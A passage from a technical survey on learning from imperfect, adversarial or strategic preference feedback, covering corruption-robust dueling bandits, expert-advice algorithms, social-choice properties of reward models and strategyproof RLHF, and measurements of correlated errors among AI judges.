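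| ω | One source, robust algorithm | 25 sources, robust algorithm | 25 sources, naive pooling (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 105 | 25 | 500 |
| 20 | 120 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 120 | 10,000 |

Averaging over 25 sources helps a lot until ω reaches about 20, where it equals √(T/m). Beyond that, the sources' deviations account for most of the regret.

The full bound multiplies both terms by d, the number of features the reward depends on, which may be large for a realistic reward model. The bound also assumes the learner knows how its environment responds to its actions. If the learner has to learn this too, the regret gains a term of order √T that doesn't shrink as m grows, because all the sources judge the same pair of outputs, so more sources provide no extra information about the environment.

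The algorithm doesn't track individual sources. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one output with probability 0.7 in every round, and one of the 25 sources prefers the other output with probability 0.7. This source deviates by 0.4 per round, or 4,000 in total. The proof depends only on the average label, which deviates by 0.016 per round, so the effective budget is 160 and the regret is of order 180. Dropping the bad source would reduce the regret to about 20. Methods that estimate each source's reliability, like those in the previous section, could therefore do much better when a few sources cause most of the deviation.

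### Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons

The robust algorithm avoids the factor of √T by discounting labels on comparisons about which it knows little. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, use a simpler version of this weighting for a learner that gets one label per round, when an adversary can reverse up to C labels in total. Each output has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown coefficients. Let u be the learner's uncertainty about the difference in reward between two outputs. It is large if earlier comparisons involved other features. Leaving out constants, the label gets the weight

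w = min(1, α/u), with α = √d/C.

Suppose there are four unrelated kinds of comparison, so d = 4, and up to 20 false labels, so α = 0.1. If the earlier labels on one kind have a total weight of n, then u is about 1/√n. The next label of that kind gets a weight of 0.1 when n = 1, 0.5 when n = 25, and 1 once n reaches 100.

Measured on the scale of the learner's margin of error, each false label shifts its estimate by at most w·u, which never exceeds α. All C false labels together shift it by at most αC = √d, about as much as the margin already allows for random noise. The learner can therefore keep roughly the same margin it would use without an adversary.

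The weights also slow learning from honest labels on unfamiliar comparisons. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty about similar ones later, which keeps the sum of w·u² over all rounds to about d. In the discounted rounds w·u = α, so u sums to at most about d/α = √d·C over those rounds. Multiplying this by the margin √d gives a regret of order dC. Without the weights, a learner would have to widen its margin by about C to be safe. Since u can sum to √(dT) over all rounds, this would add a regret term of order C√(dT).

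The weights depend on the comparison, not the answer, so they limit the damage from lies without detecting them. Shi and colleagues extend the method to more general reward models by measuring u as the disagreement among all models that still fit the data.

### Shared noise and shared bias

Shi and colleagues still assume that the sources' labels are independent Bernoulli draws once the comparison is known. This makes the variance of the average label at most 1/(4m), which is why the first term of the regret is √(T/m). If the labels have a mean correlation of ρ given the comparison, the effective number of votes, m_eff, takes the place of m in the variance. That suggests regret of order

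√(T/m_eff) + ω.

This formula is inferred from the variance, not proved. A proof would also have to control rare large errors, which the mean correlation doesn't determine. With ρ = 0.4, the 25 sources count as 2.4 independent ones, and the first term rises from 20 to 65. Adding more sources could not bring it below 63.

The formula covers errors that vary randomly from round to round. An error that recurs with a certain kind of comparison is a deviation and counts towards ω. Suppose all 25 judges overrate confident-sounding answers, and this shifts their preference probabilities by 0.4 on 1% of comparisons. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds 40 to ω, twice the level at which averaging stops helping much. Correlations measured across many items, such as Kohli's 0.39, include both kinds of error, so they can't be inserted directly into the formula.

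The budget must also hold for every sequence of comparisons the learner might generate. If the judges overrate confident answers, the learner may come to produce them in every round, and the deviation then grows to 4,000. When ω grows in proportion to T, Shi and colleagues' lower bound rules out any guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore offers little protection against a lasting bias that the learner can exploit.

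Many AI judges give the same verdict every time they see the same pair, so their preference probability is 0 or 1. If the ideal judge would prefer the better output 70% of the time, a judge that always picks it deviates by 0.3 in every round. This deviation counts against the budget even though the verdict is correct.

### Dueling bandits with adversarial feedback

Di and colleagues study a *dueling bandit* problem, in which the learner picks two options each round and learns only which one won. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option per round and observes its reward. A bandit problem is *contextual* if the best option depends on information that arrives each round, such as a user's prompt.

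Agarwal and others studied dueling bandits with reversed labels in 2021, but their adversary had to act before the learner chose a pair. The adversary in Di and colleagues' model sees both the pair and the honest label before deciding whether to reverse it. Their algorithm's regret is still of order d√T + dC, and they prove a matching lower bound. Both terms also contain a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Where the curve is flat, one output nearly always wins, so labels give little information about how much better it is. With a logistic curve, 1/κ is about 10 if rewards range from −1 to 1 and about 400 if they range from −3 to 3.

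A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes this factor from the √T term, because a good learner soon spends most rounds comparing outputs of similar quality, where the logistic curve is steep. The factor remains in the term with C, because an adversary can save its reversals for comparisons where one output is much better than the other.

The learner also needs to set a limit C̄ on the number of false labels in advance. If there are more, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to T. A limit of √T is a natural default because it doesn't change the order of the regret, but it allows only 100 false labels in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. In 2022, Jiafan He and others showed that if the adversary sees the learner's choices, no algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest data can guarantee sublinear regret once C is of order √T. Shi and colleagues' algorithm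 needs a similar limit on ω, and they suggest √(T/m), which is 20 in the example.

These limits are much tighter than the fixed shares of bad data in the previous section because the goal here is an average loss that shrinks towards zero, which requires the share of false labels to shrink too.

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead models people who improve with practice, so their deviation in round t shrinks as t^(γ − 1) for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = ½, the deviation falls from 0.1 in round 100 to 0.01 in round 10,000, and regret is still of order √T.

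*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) adds labels that arrive late and features that become visible only after the choice, such as how long a delivery took. Delays make corruption more dangerous because each label has more influence when fewer have arrived. Delays also add a term D to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, D is about 100 if delays are random with a mean of 100 rounds, but it can reach 1,000 if an adversary chooses how to distribute the same total delay. The algorithm works without being told which kind of delay is present, but its theoretical tuning still uses the sizes of the corruption and delay budgets.

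*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) returns to numerical rewards and also lets the true rewards change adversarially. Algorithms for this problem divide each observed reward by the probability that the learner would choose that option. If the learner chooses an option 1% of the time, a false reward for it is multiplied by 100. When the corruption budget is known, the paper's method still achieves a corruption term of the optimal order dC.

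| Work | Feedback per round | What can go wrong | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | One comparison | An adversary reverses up to C labels | d√T + dC |
| Cheng and colleagues | One comparison | Deviations shrink as t^(γ − 1) | max(√T, T^γ) |
| Oh | One comparison, possibly late | Up to C reversed labels, and delays | d(√T + C + D) |
| Shi and colleagues | m labels on one comparison | Each source deviates by up to ω in total | d√(T/m) + dω |

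Only Shi and colleagues' bound improves with the number of sources, and only they have to assume that labels within a round are independent.

### Prediction with expert advice

*Prediction with expert advice* uses no probability model of the sources. In each round, every source gives an answer, the learner follows one of them, and the true outcome then shows which sources were wrong. Regret here is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number made by the best single source in hindsight. This is a weaker standard than the ideal judge, because regret can be zero when every source is wrong.

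The standard method, *multiplicative weights*, reduces a source's weight by a constant factor after each mistake:

weight of source j = exp(−η × number of mistakes by j so far).

The learner then follows a source at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. To see why this works, let q be the learner's chance of a mistake in a given round. The logarithm of the total weight then changes by at most −ηq + η²/8. The total starts at m and can't fall below the final weight of the best source. Adding up the rounds gives

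expected regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln m/T), where it equals √((T/2) ln m). With T = 10,000 rounds and m = 25 sources, η is about 0.05, so each mistake reduces a source's weight by about 5%. The bound is then about 127, so if the best source makes 3,000 mistakes, the learner makes at most about 3,127 on average.

The bound holds even if sources lie, collude or change their behaviour at any time, and it does not require an honest majority. If an attacker creates fake accounts until there are a million sources, the bound only rises to 263. A developer can further reduce the influence of copies by giving a suspected group a single share of the initial weight. *Collaborative prediction with expert advice* (2016) uses a variant that allows different starting weights and learning rates. If one independent source starts with half the total weight and 24 suspected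 copies share the rest, the bound relative to the independent source falls to 59, provided that η is tuned to match.

However, the guarantee doesn't account for the accuracy gained by combining sources. If 25 independent sources are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time, but the bound only guarantees about 70%. A developer can fix this by adding the majority vote as a 26th source. This raises the bound by less than one mistake, and the learner is now compared with a source that makes only about 175 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Developers can add Dawid-Skene or any other aggregation rule in the same way, so they don't have to decide in advance which model of the sources to trust.

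*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) proves that the bound is tight for this algorithm when T is large and m is even, and almost tight when m is odd. In the paper's hardest case, two equal teams of sources take turns being right, which keeps all the weights nearly equal. Near the end, one source is right in T^(3/4) consecutive rounds while the others are wrong, and the learner shifts weight to that source too slowly. Varying η over time can reduce the worst-case regret by at most about a third.

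The choice of η also determines how well the method resists a source that earns trust to abuse it. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) considers an honest source that is right with probability μ and a malicious one that knows every true outcome. The learner predicts the weighted average of their answers, and its loss is the distance from the truth. The malicious source lies when its weight is high and otherwise tells the truth.

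Suppose μ = 0.7 and the learner halves a source's weight after each mistake. The malicious source lies when the two weights are equal. If the honest source is right in that round, the malicious source's share of the weight falls to one third, and it tells the truth until the honest source makes a mistake and the weights are equal again. In the long run the malicious source lies in 30% of rounds, so it is as accurate as the honest source. But the learner's average loss is 33.5%, compared with 30% if it followed the honest source alone, because the malicious source lies only when its share of the weight is highest.

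This is consistent with the bound, because halving the weights corresponds to η = 0.69. That is far too large for 10,000 rounds, since the term ηT/8 alone then allows a regret of more than 860. Bayraktar and colleagues show that with any fixed η the malicious source can cause extra loss proportional to T, while an adaptive version of the algorithm brings the average loss back to that of the honest source. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) describes an adaptive version that sets η to √(ln m/t) in round t, so it doesn't require T in advance.

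These guarantees require the true outcome to become known after each round. This happens with weather forecasts and program tests, but usually not with comparisons of chatbot answers, and a question of taste has no true outcome. If checking every round is impractical, the learner can wait until the sources have answered, check the outcome with probability q, and update its weights only in the rounds it checks. These checks act as a trusted sample that grows over time. The proof above then gives a bound of √(T·ln m/(2q)) on the expected regret relative to any given source, provided that the sources' answers don't depend on earlier checks. Checking 5% of the 10,000 rounds, about 500 answers, raises the bound from 127 to 567.

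## What theory says when principals disagree and report strategically

The guarantees for learning in rounds compare the learner with a true outcome or an ideal judge. When principals want different things, neither exists, and honest labels contradict one another. A developer who trains one system on those labels settles the conflict by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. A principal who understands the rule may gain by misreporting.

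### What one reward model learns from principals who differ

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers a > b > c and the other 45% rank them b > c > a. Everyone answers honestly, and the developer samples all three pairs equally often and fits one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled labels. The model gives b the highest reward, even though a majority prefers a to both b and c.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. Here, answer a beats each rival 55% of the time, so it averages 55%. Answer b beats a 45% of the time and c every time, so it averages 72.5%. Answer c averages 22.5%.

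Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the loss is smallest, its derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that for every answer y

average over z of σ(r_y − r_z) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The predicted average win rate therefore equals the observed one. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, the predicted average is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the win rates. In the example, the fitted rewards are 0 for a, 0.53 for b and −0.99 for c. These rewards give the wrong prediction for every pair. For instance, the model predicts that 63% of people prefer b to a, when only 45% do.

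Borda count also rewards misreporting. The table shows the average win rates if the 55% falsely report a > c > b, and if the 45% respond by reporting c > b > a.

| Answer | Everyone honest | The 55% misreport | Both camps misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | **55%** | 55% |
| b | **72.5%** | 45% | 22.5% |
| c | 22.5% | 50% | **72.5%** |

The lie gets the majority its favourite answer, a. Not everyone in the majority has to lie, since b loses its lead once 35% of the population has switched. The minority's reply then makes c the winner. The minority prefers c to a, but everyone in the population prefers b to c.

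### When the theorem applies

The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that the loss has a minimum. It also assumes the model can give each answer its own reward. Real reward models tie the rewards together through shared parameters, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward function linear in fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

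The result in the example depends most on equal sampling. If the developer draws both answers in a pair at random from a pool, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against that pool. Answer b leads because it wins easily against c, so a comes first if c makes up less than 10% of the pool. Anyone who controls which answers enter the comparison can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. The winner can also change by accident, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer and each one counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

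Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that the model then gives the top rank to any answer that wins all its recorded comparisons, and they offer this as a reason RLHF works well in practice. But that answer may not be the population's winner. If a different random person labels each pair in the example, a wins both its comparisons 30% of the time and b wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get the same reward.

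If each pair has several labels, the developer can instead train on the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues show that the model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the example, this rule ranks answer *a* first.

Whether b is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the 55% value a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 45% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5, then b averages 0.95 and a 0.55. If the 55% value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 45% at 0.8, 1 and 0.9, then a averages 0.91 and b 0.51. As long as people always choose the answer they prefer, both populations produce the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come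 from well-off families and mildly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grants out, which does great harm to the few who need them.

### Models that keep principals apart

Several methods are designed to preserve the disagreement instead of averaging the labels. They differ in what the developer has to know about who gave which label.

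*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, needs no such record. The model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that A is preferred to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s indicates that something missing from the data, such as the labeller's identity or instructions, affects how people judge the answer. A developer can then avoid risky answers by ranking them on a low point of the distribution instead of its mean.

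They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, did so on 32% when it ranked answers by their mean score, but on only 13% when it ranked them by the lowest 1% of their scores. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The gain came from ranking by the lowest scores, since modelling the range did not help on its own.

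Saravanan and colleagues' result, described earlier, means that anonymous choices alone can't determine how much people persistently disagree, so the method's estimate of the spread depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The formula also treats the rewards of A and B as independent draws, so it can show that both answers are controversial, but not that the people who like one dislike the other.

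*Mixture models* learn a separate reward function for each group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, first use everyone's labels to learn a common set of features. They then search for K reward functions and assign each person to the one that best predicts their labels. Using more groups fits individuals better but leaves fewer labels for each group. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's group in advance, but must know which labels came from the same person and have more than one label from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of types, but only under assumptions about how preferences are structured.

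If each group gets its own system, groups have much less reason to misreport, because one group's labels no longer decide what another group gets. But Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting a system to each user can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

When everyone must share one system, a developer can choose the policy that is best for the worst-off group, which is a *maximin* objective. Park and colleagues place it on a scale with the ordinary average. With m sources, their combined reward is

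(1/α) · log( average over sources of exp(α·r_j) ).

As α approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward that any source assigns. A maximin rule needs labels sorted by source or group, and rewards that are comparable between people. Bradley-Terry doesn't make rewards comparable, because adding a constant to one person's rewards leaves that person's labels unchanged. Suppose one group gives answers A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. Maximin chooses B. If we add 3 to both of the second group's rewards, it chooses A, although no label has changed.

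Maximin can also give a single liar great influence. In an example by Park and colleagues, people state how strongly they favour each of two answers as percentages. The rule takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the two numbers to total 100%. One person favours the first answer 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second 80 to 20. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If the dissenter claims to favour it 87 to 13, the first answer gets about 60%, as the dissenter wanted, however many other people there are.

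| Method | What it produces | What it needs to know about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry model | A ranking by average win rate | Nothing about who gave them |
| Distributional model | A spread of rewards for each answer | Nothing about who gave them, but it assumes a shape for the spread |
| Mixture of groups | One reward function per group | Which labels came from the same person, with at least two from each |
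| Maximin | One policy for the worst-off group | Each label's source or group, and a common zero and scale for rewards |

A developer can also train without rewards. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy to win at least half of its head-to-head comparisons against any rival policy. It doesn't require labelers' identities, and in the example with three answers it chooses a. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that no method guarantees a larger share of the best possible average utility in the worst case when people follow Bradley-Terry, each person gives one comparison, and their choices are nearly noiseless. The guarantee applies only to honest labels.

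### How one strategic source can ruin the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study sources that care about what the trained system does. Each source labels n fixed comparisons. A source's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and an honest source labels according to the Bradley-Terry model with its true weights. A strategic source labels as if it had other weights. A learning rule is strategyproof if no source can raise its expected utility by labeling strategically, whatever the others report.

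They show that the maximin method MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof. Neither is a method that estimates each source's weights and maximises total utility. For the latter they construct a case in which one liar destroys nearly all the value. A version with nine sources works as follows:

- Eight sources care only about factual detail, each with a weight of 1/8. Answer a has one unit of detail, near enough, so its total value is about 1.
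- The ninth cares only about mentions of a certain brand. Answer b has 0.01 units of these, so its total value is 0.01. It also has about one unit of emoji, which nobody cares about.
- The ninth source claims to care about emoji with a weight of 1, the largest the model allows. Since b has very slightly more emoji than a has detail, b appears to be worth more, and the system chooses it.

Total utility falls by 99%, while the ninth source gets its best possible result. With yes/no labels, a source exaggerates a preference by choosing more consistently. Each of the eight honest sources picks a detailed answer over one without detail 53% of the time, which is what a weight of 1/8 implies. The ninth picks the answer with emoji 73% of the time. It can outweigh the honest sources because their preferences are weak, but it could not if each of them had a weight of 1.

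### Why every strategyproof rule can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof rule with m sources gets at most 1/m of the best possible total utility in the worst case, no matter how many labels it collects. With nine sources, that limit is about 11%.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. It concerns voting rules that choose one winner from the voters' rankings, where at least three candidates can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting, one fixed voter always decides the result. The argument runs as follows:

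1. Turn any election into a learning problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature. Each voter becomes a source who values the first choice at 1, the second at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing.
2. If the learning rule is strategyproof, so is the voting rule that it defines. It must therefore obey a dictator or only ever choose between two fixed answers.
3. Suppose it obeys a dictator whose favourite everyone else ranks last, while everyone else's favourite is the dictator's second choice. The rule picks an answer worth about 1 in total and passes over one worth about m.
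4. Suppose it only ever chooses between two fixed answers. On some problems nobody values either of them.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictators and rules limited to two answers. If there are many answers, and every source has a different favourite but the same second choice, such a lottery nearly always misses that second choice. The bound can't be improved, at least when every answer is worth zero or more to everyone, because following one of the m sources at random is strategyproof and achieves it. This rule gets at least 1/m of the best total, since each source has a 1/m chance of getting its favourite.

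This is a worst case over all possible preferences, so it doesn't predict a ninefold loss on ordinary data. The result also requires at least three answers. With only two, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less can never help you. Yes/no votes don't have this protection if the developer trains a reward model on many of them and uses it to choose among thousands of answers.

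### The pessimistic median

The impossibility disappears if preferences have enough structure. Suppose three people want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. If the system uses the average, the third person can report 1,500 and get exactly 600. If it uses the median, the result is 200 whatever number above 200 that person reports. Hervé Moulin studied when rules of this kind are strategyproof in 1980. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the idea to reward weights:

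1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each source's labels, which gives an estimated weight for every feature.
2. Draw a margin of error around each source's estimate. Its width shrinks as √(d/n).
3. Pick one set of weights from within each source's margin and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks, to get the set of all plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the plausible median under which it does worst, and choose the policy with the highest score. This is the pessimistic step, which avoids policies that look good only because data about them are scarce.

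The method requires policies that can set the average level of each feature independently, so that the achievable combinations form what the paper calls a hyperrectangle. If the weights are also known exactly, the best policy maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes the rest. A median is positive when most sources want more of the feature, so the rule is a separate majority vote on each feature, and lying doesn't help because each vote has only two options.

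Real features often conflict. Suppose an answer can be detailed or brief but not both. Three sources give detail and brevity the weights (0.6, 0.5), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.9). The medians are 0.4 for detail and 0.5 for brevity, so the system chooses brevity. The first source prefers detail. If it reports a weight of 0 for brevity, the median for brevity falls to 0.3 and the system chooses detail.

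With a limited number of labels, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so a source may happen to gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the expected gain from lying is at most of order κ·√(d/n), where κ is large if the source's comparisons provide little information about some policy the system could adopt. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels from each source.

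The loss in average utility is at most of order

√(d/m) + m·√(d/n),

where the second term also grows if the comparisons say little about the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimation errors. More sources reduce the first term but increase the second. Ignoring constants and coverage, keeping the two equal takes n = m³ labels per source. For 40 sources, about as many as trained InstructGPT, that is 64,000 comparisons each. The factor of m remains in the bound even if all sources want the same thing, although simply pooling their labels would then make every extra source useful.

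The first term also depends on the population. The proof treats the sources' weights as random draws and bounds the gap between their median and their average for any distribution without heavy tails. The gap can shrink to zero as sources are added only if the distribution's median and mean are equal. Suppose five in nine people mildly want more of a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and the other four strongly want less, with a weight of −1. The median stays at 0.1 and the average at −0.39 however many people take part, so the rule always follows the majority's mild preference.

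### Payments and changing weights

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without restricting the policies. Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that charges each participant for the harm done to the others. Sources report how likely they think it is that one answer is better, or how strongly they favour it. The system picks the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each source then pays

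(the others' total distance from the result) − (their total distance if this source had not taken part).

Suppose three sources have true opinions of 20%, 60% and 60%, and each source's loss is the squared difference between its true opinion and the result. If all three report truthfully, the result is the average, 47%. Each 60% source then has a loss of 0.018 and a charge of 0.009, for a total of 0.027. If one of them reports 80% instead, the result rises to 53%. Its loss falls to 0.004, but its charge rises to 0.036, so its total rises to 0.040 and it is worse off. The same is true of any lie by a single source. The mechanism also maximises total utility as calculated from the reports.

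Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, mention complicated billing. Park and colleagues reply that a government agency overseeing a shared model could impose the charges as a tax, and that AI companies could adjust what they pay each labeller. The second suggestion seems feasible for contractors, whose wages a company already sets, but it is much harder to imagine for ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. The mechanism also needs percentages instead of yes/no labels, and it assumes that everyone trades money against influence at the same rate, since otherwise a rich principal can afford more influence than a poor one.

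Hao and Duan avoid money by paying in influence. In each round the sources report probabilities and the system uses their weighted average. Customers later reveal which answer was really better, and each source's weight is multiplied by

1 − α · (average squared error of its reports),

with a small α. A source that believes an answer has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims to be certain, so honesty preserves the most weight. The regret relative to the best source is of order √T, much as for multiplicative weights. The supporting simulations use randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so they check the algorithm but not how labellers respond to it.

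The method assumes that sources care only about how much weight they receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that sources care about the final policy. Such a source might earn weight to abuse it later, as in Bayraktar and colleagues' model. The method also needs a true outcome, like multiplicative weights, and penalises minority tastes, like the Dawid-Skene model. If 70% of customers prefer short answers, a source that honestly reports a firm preference for long ones has an expected error of 0.7, while one that honestly reports a firm preference for short ones has an expected error of 0.3.

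This difference in assumed motives also explains why results about medians seem to conflict. Hao and Duan prove that a median rule is not truthful, because sources that want their own report to be chosen all converge on the same number. A source that cares only about the result has no such reason to change its report.

### Coalitions

The definition of a strategyproof rule covers only deviations by one source while the others' reports stay fixed. In a large population, one person's labels rarely change the result, so a campaign by many people is often the greater danger. The manipulation in the Borda example required false rankings from 35% of the population.

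Protection against coalitions is a stricter requirement than protection against individuals, so the 1/m limit applies to it as well. The pessimistic median resists coalitions when there is only one feature. Anyone who would gain from a change in the result was already voting for it, so a coalition whose members all gain has no votes to add. With two features, sources can trade votes. Suppose three sources have these weights for warmth and brevity, and the policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1:

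| Source | Weight for warmth | Weight for brevity | Utility if all are honest | Utility if 1 and 2 trade votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

When every source reports honestly, a majority opposes each of the two features, brevity and warmth. If source 1 pretends to want brevity and source 2 pretends to want warmth, each feature gets a majority in favor. The two colluders gain, but total utility falls from 0.2 to −0.2, even with unlimited labels.

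The deal is fragile because the rule is still strategyproof for each source individually. If source 1 breaks its promise and reports honestly, it gets warmth without brevity and its utility rises to 1.1. Strangers who can't check each other's labels may therefore fail to cooperate, but one person with two accounts doesn't have this problem.

Payments don't prevent collusion either. In the example with opinions of 20%, 60% and 60%, suppose both 60% sources report 80%. The result is then exactly 60%, so each has zero distance loss and pays a charge of 0.020, which is less than the combined loss and charge of 0.027 that each had under honest reporting. Each colluder's false report lowers the other's charge by making the other's influence look less harmful to the group. The remaining source's loss rises from 0.071 to 0.160.

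## Experiments that measure how correlated AI judges are

Most of the methods in the earlier sections depend on how strongly the sources' errors are correlated, and that correlation can't be derived from theory. Researchers have measured it for AI models by asking many of them the same questions, scoring the answers against gold labels and comparing the mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a question that both get wrong. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.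 On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Two unrelated models can agree on their shared errors more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of the mistakes and the others 15% each, the models will agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. The measure is also no use for yes/no feedback, since two sources that are both wrong about a yes/no question always agree. Yes/no feedback calls for ρ, which measures whether the sources tend to be wrong on the same items.

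Comparing pairs of models, Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a developer raises agreement on errors by 2 to 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raises it by 8. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models of average accuracy from different developers agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed on about 74%. According to Kim and colleagues, Shashwat Goel and others also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel's measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model assigns to each answer as well as the answer it chooses.

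Shared errors distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the key for grading others. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It underrates stronger models, because it marks a right answer as wrong when it missed that answer itself. Some judges especially overrated models from their own developer.

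### Mistakes in the gold labels

If a gold label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the labeling mistake looks like an error the judges share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 tested models were marked wrong. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer. For six of those seven, the gold label was wrong or more than one option was correct. The paper treats these cases as exceptional, since most of the labels are right.

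Even a few wrong gold labels can make accurate judges look much more correlated than they are. Suppose nine judges err independently on yes/no questions and 5% of the gold labels are wrong. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the measured correlation is 0.03 and the nine judges appear to supply 7.0 effective votes. If each is right 90% of the time, the measured correlation is 0.25 and they appear to supply 3.0. Wrong labels could therefore account for part of the greater similarity between accurate models.

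Errors in human ratings can also make models' errors look more correlated than they are. In a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and correlated the models' deviations from a human's ratings. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different developers. An error in the human's rating changes both models' deviations by the same amount. If the human's errors varied as much as each model's, the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models' own errors were independent.

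### Nine judges with two effective votes

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, studied a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets on *natural language inference*. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Earlier researchers had collected labels from 100 people for each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with a fixed label for the better answer in each pair.

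| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Predicted accuracy if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

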